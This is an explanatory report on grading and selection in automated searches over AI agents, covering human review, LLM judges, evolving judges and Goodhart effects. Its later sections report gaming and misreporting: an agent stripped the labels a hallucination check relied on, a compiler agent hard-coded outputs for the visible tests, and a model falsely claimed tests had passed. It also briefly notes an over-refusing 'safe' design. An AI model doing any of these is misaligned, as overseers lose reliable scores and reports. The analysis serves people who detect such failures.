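If a grader mislabels a fraction ε of both correct and incorrect outputs, the measured difference in success rate between two designs is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 outputs per design with a perfect grader, or 255 hours of reading for both designs. With an error rate of 10%, it takes about 2,400 outputs per design and 400 hours, and with 20%, about 4,300 outputs and 720 hours.

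Having three people grade each output and taking the majority verdict would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%, if their errors are independent. The comparison would then need only about 1,720 outputs per design, but about 5,200 readings, more than twice as many as with single grading. Reviewers' time is usually better spent on new outputs, unless each output is very expensive to produce. Grading a small share of outputs twice is still useful, because the error rate can be estimated from how often reviewers disagree. Two reviewers who each err independently 10% of the time disagree on 18% of outputs. If they tend to make the same errors, however, they disagree less often, and the estimate will be too low.

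### A company that doubled its output of code

At software companies, AI already produces work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

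The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Measure | Before the surge | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
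| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Review also became slower for changes the company labelled as AI-written. After the mandate, these changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on them but did not ask for more rounds of revision.

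The quality measures changed little. AI-authored changes were about as likely to be merged as comparable ones, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely than expected, given their activity level, to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and colleagues acknowledge that these coarse measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so the study is stronger evidence against a sudden drop in quality than against a slow one.

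He and colleagues conclude that human attention became the bottleneck, and the time changes spent in the queue supports this. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes were merged without a written human comment.

The company still doubled its output despite the need for review, but careful reading became scarce. The 20% delay does not prove a shortage of reviewers, since most of it arose after a person had begun the review, and developers with twice as many changes in progress may also be slower to respond. The comparison is correlational, because developers chose which changes to write with AI, and it comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets.

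Data from public projects partly support this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 AI organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI closed without explicit review.

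These studies measure how much reviewing people do, not how many errors they miss. A company can merge code that nobody has read, but a search that depends on human scores stops without them, so its reviewers are under pressure to approve quickly. If they approve a share s of outputs without reading them, the measured difference between two designs is the true difference multiplied by 1 − s. With half the outputs approved unread, a true lead of five points is measured as 2.5.

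### Four places for scarce hours

A team that doesn't have time for 800 hours of review has to decide which outputs people will read. The last three options below also need an automatic score to guide the search in the meantime.

| What people grade | Hours in the worked case | Delay during the search | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output of every candidate | 800 | 10 hours per candidate with one reviewer | Few faults in principle, more as attention falls |
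| All outputs of three finalists | 30 | None until the end | Good designs that the automatic score rejected |
| A random 5% of all outputs | 40 | None | Small differences between candidates, and rare faults |
| 300 outputs as labels for an automatic judge | 50 | One wait before the search | Kinds of output that the labels don't cover |

If people review only the finalists, they focus on the designs that the team might use. With 60 outputs reviewed per design, each finalist's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the review can expose a bad design but can't rank three good ones. It also comes too late to redirect the search. If the automatic score has favoured confident but shallow research summaries across 80 candidates, all three finalists may have that fault.

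The random sample contains 240 outputs, or three per candidate if the team spreads it evenly. Three outputs are too few to estimate one candidate's success rate with any precision, but all 240 together show how far the automatic grader can be trusted. If people disagree with the grader on 10% of the sample, the standard error of that figure is about 2 points. A fault that affects 1% of all outputs has a 91% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. A fault in six of a single candidate's 60 outputs has only a 28% chance of appearing, and that candidate may win. Reviewers can read the sample while the search continues, so the only constraint is how many outputs they can read per day.

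Spending human time on labels for a judge has the widest effect, because 50 hours of work then influence the scores of all 4,800 outputs. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues used the same idea in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2006), where they trained predictors of a user's scores for designs of tiny mechanical resonators. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes systems that update such a predictor after every human choice and use it to guide the generations between choices. The user then has less immediate control, and the predictor may follow the latest choices too closely or not closely enough. A team should therefore keep some of its labelling hours for outputs from late in the search, which may differ considerably from the early ones.

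The options can be combined. Labelling 300 outputs, sampling 5% and reviewing three finalists takes 120 hours, 15% of the time for the full review. Some recent searches use little or no human grading. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), a model judge replaces the fitness function. *EvoGens* (2026), a search over research ideas, omits expert evaluation "due to practical constraints" and acknowledges that its automated measures may not capture the ideas' scientific value. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) uses a model that judges images to steer the evolution of simulated creatures. It includes a human-graded run only as an auxiliary comparison, kept small because grading is slow and tiring.

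### When the delay is worth accepting

Human review is easiest to justify where a mistake would be expensive. At $90 an hour, reviewing the three finalists costs $2,700. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leading design has a serious fault and the review would catch half of such faults. The review then pays for itself if the fault would cost more than

$2,700 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $108,000.

An agent that drafts internal notes is unlikely to do much damage, but one that changes payment software might. If candidate agents can affect real systems during the search, people have to do some review before running them, however long the delay.

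Large programs take the longest to review, and automatic tests may miss the most in them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on visible tests of single features with their scores on hidden tests that combined those features. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide to which programs most need human review.

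People are also useful while a team is still working out what it wants. Takagi describes a nurse-scheduling system that proposes a timetable that is optimal by its own rules. If the head nurse finds the timetable unacceptable, she adds the missing constraint to the fitness function and restarts the search. Her correction affects every later candidate, whereas a low grade would affect only the timetable she graded. A similar correction might have helped the AgentBreeder search described earlier, because a person who read a few replies from its apparently safest science design would soon have noticed that it was refusing ordinary questions.

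Reviewers can also give the search more information than a score. In another experiment that Takagi surveys, users evolved a picture of a face and could lock any feature that already looked right. Each step took 30% longer, but the search needed fewer steps, so the total time fell, and the final picture was significantly closer to the target. Similarly, an expert could help a meta-agent by pointing out that a research summary ignores contrary evidence.

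It therefore makes sense to concentrate open-ended review at the start of a search. Reading ten outputs from each of the first 12 candidates takes 20 hours. If a reviewer finds a missing requirement at that stage, they can still turn it into a test or a grading rule before the search has used most of its budget.

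## Using a model as the judge

Once reviewers have put a requirement into words, a language model can check every output against it. The program sends the model the task, the output and a list of criteria (a rubric), and asks for a verdict in a fixed format that it can convert into a number. The initial paper reviewer in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves evaluators together with agents, was a single call of this kind. The model had to read the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and answer "Accept" or "Reject".

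A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, or use tools to inspect the work. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that opens files and application records itself. In one task, an agent had to complete a budget workbook. At first the judge checked only labels and headers, but a later version read the expense and revenue cells, which gave it enough data to recompute the totals.

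*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong LLM judges matched human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. That agreement is not enough for a search, because the search acts on the judge's approvals.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 5% of new candidates improve on their parents, and a judge deciding which ones do is right 90% of the time, both on real improvements and on the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, it approves 45 of the 50 real improvements and 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 approved candidates, or 32%, are real improvements.

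In general, if a share π of the candidates are improvements, and the judge approves a share t of those and a share f of the others, the share of approvals that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If half the candidates were improvements, 90% of the same judge's approvals would be correct. If only 5% were improvements, the judge could wrongly approve only about one in 200 of the other candidates and still reach 90%. Average agreement can be high even when a judge finds no improvements. In the 5% case, a judge that rejected every candidate would be right 95% of the time.

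Asking the judge twice helps only if its two verdicts are wrong on different candidates. If the errors were independent, 81% of the candidates that passed both times would be real. But the same model with the same rubric will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

The share of a judge's accepted changes that are improvements depends heavily on how many good candidates it is given. In the system built by Lin and colleagues, the judge rejected 89.3% of the changes that made an agent's result worse, about the same as in the example, yet 77.6% of the changes it accepted were improvements. For both figures to hold, at least 27% of the changes that made a measurable difference must have been improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments, described earlier, the share of rewrites that improved on their predecessor ranged from 4% to 39%, so a judge that works well in one search may work badly in another.

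Many searches instead average the judge's verdicts over a candidate's outputs. Wrong verdicts then shrink the measured difference between two designs, as they do with fallible human reviewers. If t is now the share of good outputs that the judge approves, and f the share of bad outputs it approves, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by t − f. Judging more outputs can make up for this, as long as t and f are the same for both designs.

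### Choosing among similar answers

A judge can also agree well with reference scores because it recognises which tasks are hard, but this doesn't help a search in which every candidate attempts the same tasks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with the highest judge score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

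Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. The 7,000 test pairs included 500 deliberately easy ones, which inflates both figures, and the advantage was less consistent when the judge chose among four answers. Pairwise judging is also hard to scale because eighty candidates form 3,160 pairs per task, so a search usually has the budget to compare each candidate with only a few others.

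Other tests also find a gap between agreeing with people and making good choices. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were worse at picking the one sound piece of work from a group than at telling it from a single flawed one. Some drop is unavoidable. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would place the sound work above all seven flawed rivals only 48% of the time.

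Using a judge can give worse results than choosing answers without one. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose among four answers to each of 30 questions and picked a correct one for three of them. Always taking the first answer gave four correct answers, and a majority vote gave six. These counts are too small to prove that the judge did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

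### Long answers and familiar prose

Random errors by the judge slow a search, but errors that favour one design can make the search pick it even when it is no better than the others. Suppose two designs each succeed on half of their tasks, and the judge approves 90% of the good outputs from both. The first design writes long answers, and the judge approves 30% of its bad outputs, compared with 10% for the second. The first design then scores 60% and the second 50%, so the search picks the first even though both succeed equally often.

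This length bias is well known. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes judges that give longer outputs higher scores even when the extra text adds no substance. It also describes position bias, in which a judge favours an answer because of its position in the prompt. A simple remedy for position bias is to present each pair in both orders and accept a change only if the verdict stays the same, as Lin and colleagues do. Length bias is harder to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better.

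Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own text may simply be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, and not only to which model wrote it. If every candidate in a search runs on the same model, the bias may raise all the scores by a similar amount without changing the ranking. It is more likely to matter when one design quotes its sources and another rewrites them in the model's own style.

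The paper-reviewing experiments in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* suggest how large the effect could be. One reviewer agent accepted 45% of a set of human-written papers, half of which people had accepted. It accepted between 64% and 86% of the papers from three writing agents, which is 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for the human-written papers. The reviewer and the writing agents all ran on GPT-5.5. No person reviewed the generated papers, so some of the difference could reflect a real difference in quality.

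### Replacing the judge during the search

A team can reduce these errors by improving the judge, but scores from the old judge and the new one are then not comparable. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed around this problem. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their surroundings adapt too. Each candidate in the archive contains a task agent, a judge and the code that edits them both, so the search produces new judges as it goes along. The program handles them as follows:

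1. It freezes one judge. Until the next checkpoint, only that judge's verdicts count towards the agents' scores.
2. Meanwhile, judges from other candidates grade items from an anchor, a fixed set with known labels. For paper reviewing, the labels are people's decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the checkpoint, the program compares the frozen judge with its challengers, using the 5th percentile of each one's estimated accuracy on the anchor. This is the same cautious estimate that the search uses to choose its final agent. The frozen judge keeps its place in a tie.
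4. If a challenger wins, the program erases every score that depended on the old judge and recalculates the rankings. Test results and anchor results remain. Older agents get new scores only when the search returns to them.

The intervals between checkpoints double, so judges can change often at the start and rarely later. This keeps the total number of records the program has to reprocess below twice the number of evaluations. Erasing the old scores also matters, because in a control run that kept them, the old verdicts outweighed the new ones. The ranking after a change of judge therefore had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking before it, and replacements eventually stopped.

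### What the anchor guarantees

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* includes a proof that limits how much worse a new judge can be. Let Q be a judge's true accuracy on the whole anchor and b the estimate that the program uses in the comparison. If b is within η of Q for every judge, then

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The middle step holds because the new judge had the higher estimated accuracy. If the old judge is right on 70% of the anchor and every estimate is within five points of the true accuracy, the new judge is right on at least 60%. If accuracy is measured exactly, η is zero and each replacement raises the accuracy.

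The guarantee is weak with a realistic anchor. If a judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, the 5th percentile for its accuracy is about 0.62. Even if its true accuracy is exactly 70%, η is at least 0.08, so the bound allows a fall of 16 points. Over several replacements, each one could cause a fall that large. In practice the losses should be smaller, because the cautious estimate understates most judges' accuracy and these errors partly cancel in a comparison.

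Challengers with short records are a greater risk. The program considers a judge after only five anchor verdicts. Six correct verdicts out of six give a 5th percentile of 0.65, which is enough to replace the judge that got 70 out of 100 right. A challenger that is right only 70% of the time has a 12% chance of getting its first six verdicts right, and a long search has many challengers.

The bound is also limited to the anchor, the fixed set of items on which Q measures accuracy. The search keeps changing the outputs that the judge has to grade, so the judge could get worse on those outputs while improving on the anchor, without violating the bound.

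On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, a code reviewer's anchor score was a poor guide to how well it judged the patches that the search itself produced. For each task, the anchor contained two patches by other models, one that passed the benchmark's hidden tests and one that failed, usually by a narrow margin. The search changed its reviewer 11 times, and the anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. The next-to-last reviewer scored 0.36, up from 0.22 for the one before it. But on the search's own patches, it approved 92.0% of those that passed the tests and 92.0% of those that failed. These rates are rough because only 25 of the patches failed, but the earlier reviewers were almost as bad at telling passing patches from failing ones.

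The final reviewer approved 35.0% of the passing patches and 20.8% of the failing ones. That makes t − f about 0.14, so a ten-point difference in pass rate between two coding agents would change the reviewer's approval rate by only 1.4 points. About 75% of all the patches it reviewed passed the tests, compared with 83% of those it approved.

### Results with and without a human or a test

The table compares the search with a baseline that uses a fixed evaluator. The first four rows are based on tests or human labels, and the last two on other models' judgments.

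| Task | Check on the result | Judge changes | Judge fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming | Hidden tests, 28 tasks | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot programming | Tests, 166 tasks | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Reviewing papers | Human decisions, 100 papers | 84% | 88% |
| Grading proofs (smaller model) | Human grades, 548 proofs | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Writing papers | Four model reviewers, 100 papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted |
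| Writing proofs | Three model graders, 20 problems | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 |

On DeepSWE, the new agent solved 23 tasks and the other solved 21. Even if they differed on only two tasks, the new agent would have a lead at least this large one time in four if the agents were equally good. With more reasoning effort, the lead was two tasks at the medium setting and one at high. The search also used 587 million tokens to reach its best coder, compared with 429 million for the baseline.

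The changing judge probably did not produce this lead. The best coder appeared after only three changes of reviewer, when the reviewers still approved nearly every patch, so their scores can hardly have guided the search towards it. Edits to the agent itself may have helped more, such as a checklist of the task's requirements and an instruction to add new regression tests. The evolved design does look better than a standard harness around the same model, GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness solved 68.8% of the 28 tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort.

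On Polyglot, the lead is 119 tasks against 116, which is also within the noise. The claim that the search needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens is more interesting. In an experiment on training a simulated robot, the search added obstacles to a walking course, changing the task instead of the judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports that this led to better training for jumping, which the search had never scored.

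The best evidence that the judges themselves improve comes from proof grading. On 100 held-out proofs with human grades, the evolved grader was more accurate than the baseline's, and the search that produced it cost a third as much. The comparison in the table comes from a separate experiment with a smaller model. The 95% intervals in that experiment, 57.6% to 76.9% and 55.9% to 75.1%, overlap almost completely, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

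The gain in paper writing looks much larger. Acceptance rose from 21.8% to 38.8% at about the same search cost, and to 40.5% after the search had used five times as many tokens. The gain doesn't depend on the reviewer used in the search, since the average without it still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. But the writers and reviewers all ran on GPT-5.5, so the reviewers may share a preference for its prose. They also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%. The experiment shows that the writer learned to satisfy these reviewers, but the scientific quality of its papers remains unknown.

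For proof writing, the new agent's advantage depends partly on the search's own grader. With that grader removed from the panel, the new agent scores 4.03 out of 7, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a hand-designed proof-writing system. On the full panel, the hand-designed system also earns full marks more often than the new agent, on 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3%.

### How far a search can go beyond its labels

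Alex Iacob, the first author of the Red Queen paper, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that with a fixed test "the efficacy of the test becomes a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". In one of the paper's control runs, for example, the search kept the same reviewer throughout. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

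A changing judge can also take account of outputs that the anchor lacks. The papers in the anchor were all human-written, so the search added a pool of generated papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and made rejecting them count for a quarter of a new reviewer's score. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of papers from the new writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84%. The search went beyond the anchor only by following the researchers' rule that every paper in the pool should be rejected, and nobody checked whether some of them deserved acceptance.

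Two other systems edit their judges without using labels to make the edits. One is *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which alternates between improving an agent and improving its judge, and uses labelled examples only to choose which version to keep and when to stop. On SpreadsheetBench, where exact cell contents decide success, the agent's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.7%. The best rival method, with the starting judge held fixed, reached 82.8%. A variant of DUET that improved only the agent, with the benchmark's own evaluator as a fixed judge, also reached 84.7%. The evolving judge's agreement with the correct results rose only from 71.9% to 72.8%, so a better judge probably explains little of the agent's gain.

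The grader improved more on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, where its agreement with the benchmark's own evaluator rose from 68.4% to 78.5%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no human judgements. Their tests also show that a grader can get worse as it evolves. On a finance benchmark, agreement started at 67.9% and rose to 75.0% with the full method, but fell to 62.7% when the program took its training tasks in a fixed order, a drop nobody would have noticed without labels.

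Lin and colleagues use no labels while the system runs. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflows, their agent completed 37.0%, compared with 22.3% for the unmodified agent and 42.6% for a search that used the true scores. An adaptation of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its anchor completed 33.7%. So a search can get much of the benefit of true scores without them, at least when the judge can check what the agent did in the application's records. For a research paper, there is no such record of whether the argument is sound. Even with records, the agent and the judge can misread the evidence in the same way. In one finance task, the judge mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a wrong output.

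The opposing view is that the anchor remains the limit, however much the judge evolves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* accepts much of this, warning in its discussion of limitations that a weak or biased anchor lets judges drift, while a good one confines them to its own standard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *Who Grades the Grader?* They built a metric from small automatic checks and trained it to match the labels on only ten items. An agent that improved against this metric achieved 88% to 110% of the gain available from true scores or the best existing rubric. When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its anchor, it collapsed into a check that detected nothing useful.

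Ten labels can therefore be enough to guide a search, but they are too few to measure the judge's accuracy. If a judge agrees with 80% of them, the standard error is 13 points. To show with 95% confidence that a judge approves at most 1% of bad candidates, a team needs to test it on about 300 known bad ones and see no false approvals. In the opening example, a 1% false approval rate would raise the share of real improvements among the approvals from 32% to 83%. The labelled cases should come from the search itself, since the DeepSWE reviewers could improve on other models' patches and still approve nearly everything their own search produced.

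## How search exploits a cheap grader

A search responds to a higher score in the same way whether the score comes from an improvement or from a grader's mistake. Suppose an honest design solves 50% of its tasks. A second design solves only 40%, but a weakness in the grader also gives it credit for a third of its failures. Its expected score is

0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 60%.

With the flawed grader, the worse design gets the higher score about 87% of the time at 60 task runs per design, and more than 99.9% of the time at 600. If the grader were sound, the same extra runs would cut the chance of picking the worse design from 13% to less than 0.1%. More runs reduce random error but not systematic error, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Cheap graders tend to have more systematic flaws because they check less of each output.

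### Four types of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The table's definitions follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), and its examples apply them to agent designs.

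| Type | How the score and the objective come apart | Example in a search over agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score measures the objective imperfectly, so top scores include luck and other irrelevant influences | A design wins partly because the model's random choices went its way |
| Extremal | The relation holds for ordinary candidates but changes at the extremes | Refusing a few dangerous requests is safe, but refusing everything also earns top marks for safety |
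| Causal | The score and the objective go together without one causing the other | Careful agents write longer reports, but making an agent write longer reports doesn't make it careful |
| Adversarial | Someone or something games the measure | A candidate removes the records that the grader reads |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. It calls this the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The winner's curse correction given earlier does this by moving each score towards the average. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary candidates may not show how the relation between score and objective changes outside their range.

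The same correction can badly overestimate a candidate that exploits the grader. In the earlier example, candidates truly average 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose one candidate scores 90% through a flaw in the grader. With 60 runs per candidate, the formula estimates its true success rate at 49%. With 240 runs, the estimate rises to 64%, because the formula corrects less for luck when there are more runs. The candidate's true rate may still be 40% or lower.

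### Best-of-n selection

The best-known measurements of how selection makes a grader less reliable come from chatbot training. The grader there is a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score, so selection gets stronger as n grows.

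Collecting enough human preferences to measure the true quality of the chosen answers would have been very expensive. In their experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the small models and scored the results with the gold one. The strength of selection is

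d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the chatbot's usual one. The gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. True quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, with quality in standard deviations of the gold score.

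| Answers to choose from (n) | Strength of selection (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the gain would fall to zero at about 24 million answers. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so a team that saw only that score would not notice the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues argue that regressional error alone could not explain the fall. If the errors are independent of true quality and follow a bell curve, a higher score always implies higher expected quality, though the gain in quality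 is smaller than the gain in score. They attribute most of the fall to extremal failures, such as a reward model that learns to give higher scores to longer answers and still does so when extra length no longer helps.

### What later work adds

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews later work and reports that similar rises and falls have been found in training methods that use no separate reward model. The researchers also measured how much the peak improves with more preference data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the best gold score it reached.

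The peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between the smallest and largest datasets, M grows 500-fold but √(ln M) grows by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Growth was also slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

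Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit in a simplified model, where the true qualities of answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the divergence d², and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection cannot raise the limit. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth choosing among grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons might justify choosing among twice as many answers, but it would hardly change the best achievable gain.

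A grader's rare, large errors matter most. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, or how often that gap is very large. Longer tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

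A small calculation shows how this could happen in a search over agents. Suppose candidates' true scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the grader measures them exactly, except that one candidate in 100 has a flaw that gives it a score of 90% whatever its quality. The chance that none of n candidates has the flaw is 0.99ⁿ. If a flawed candidate appears, the search picks it, and its true quality is, on average, the same as any other candidate's. The expected true gain over an average candidate is then about 4.2 points with ten candidates, 4.6 with 25, 3.3 with 80 and almost nothing with 1,000. If flawed candidates are worse than average, as they would be if they had stopped doing the task, a long search can be expected to pick an agent that is worse than the average candidate.

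The best-of-n curve doesn't give a safe number of candidates for an agent search. Best-of-n draws independent answers from one fixed model, so n determines d. In an agent search, each candidate is usually an edit of an earlier one, and 80 edits may end up close to the starting design or far from it. The curve also differed between two methods of optimising against the same reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the answering model's weights, followed d(α − β ln d) and took much more divergence to reach a similar gain.

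The graders differ too. A reward model's errors may grow gradually as answers become unusual, but a single edit can make a test suite exploitable. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the grader, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

### The agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment involved this kind of manipulation. When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the search to try to stop this behaviour.

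To detect invented tool calls, the program added special labels to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the labels also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for showing no sign of imitation, and then up to one more for using tools in every model call, so the highest possible average was 2.0. The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves.

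In 150 iterations, the search found two promising agents. One reached 1.67 without exploiting the check. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls so that they could recognise invented ones, then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the text. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the labels from the record, although it was instructed not to change them. The model had no labels to imitate, so the check missed the hallucinations, which continued.

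A search that returned its top scorer would have returned the wrong agent. Testing on 300 tasks instead of three would not have prevented this, because the labels would have been missing from every record. The change would have raised the score whether or not the agent meant to cheat. In the code, it looks like a switch to a more structured log format.

Zhang and colleagues report that exploitation was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The perfect scorer shows that hiding the code did not fully prevent exploitation.

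### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

The software company Weco AI built SpecBench to measure this problem in programming. As described earlier, its visible tests check single features and its hidden tests check combinations of them. Zhao and colleagues wrote 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and a reference program passes them all. The measure is

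gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every combination of agent and search strategy had a visible score close to 100%, so the combinations differed mostly in their hidden scores. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. This fits the earlier finding that the gap grows by 27 to 28 points for each tenfold increase in program size (R² = 0.21).

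The clearest case of exploitation came from the task of writing a C compiler. One program in the search used an existing compiler to compute the expected outputs of the visible test programs in advance, and stored them in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

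Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies. AIDE is a tree search that usually extends the best-scoring program. The linear strategy repeatedly revises one program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program but keeps the best version so far. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. With Codex, Autoresearch produced the largest gap and AIDE produced the best hidden score. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. No strategy consistently produced a smaller gap than the others. The choice of model affected the gap more than the choice of strategy did, and weaker models had larger gaps.

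Longer search did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. It increased late in the search for AIDE and the linear strategy, and was flatter for Autoresearch. The worst cases often got worse as the search continued.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, found a steeper trend in 43 tasks on speeding up code for graphics processors. The public score measured the speed of one piece of code, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with that code in it. The share of cases with a public gain but no private one rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of this rise may come from the definition, because a case counts only once its public score has improved. Also, doubling the speed of code that takes up 2% of training time might not measurably speed up training as a whole.

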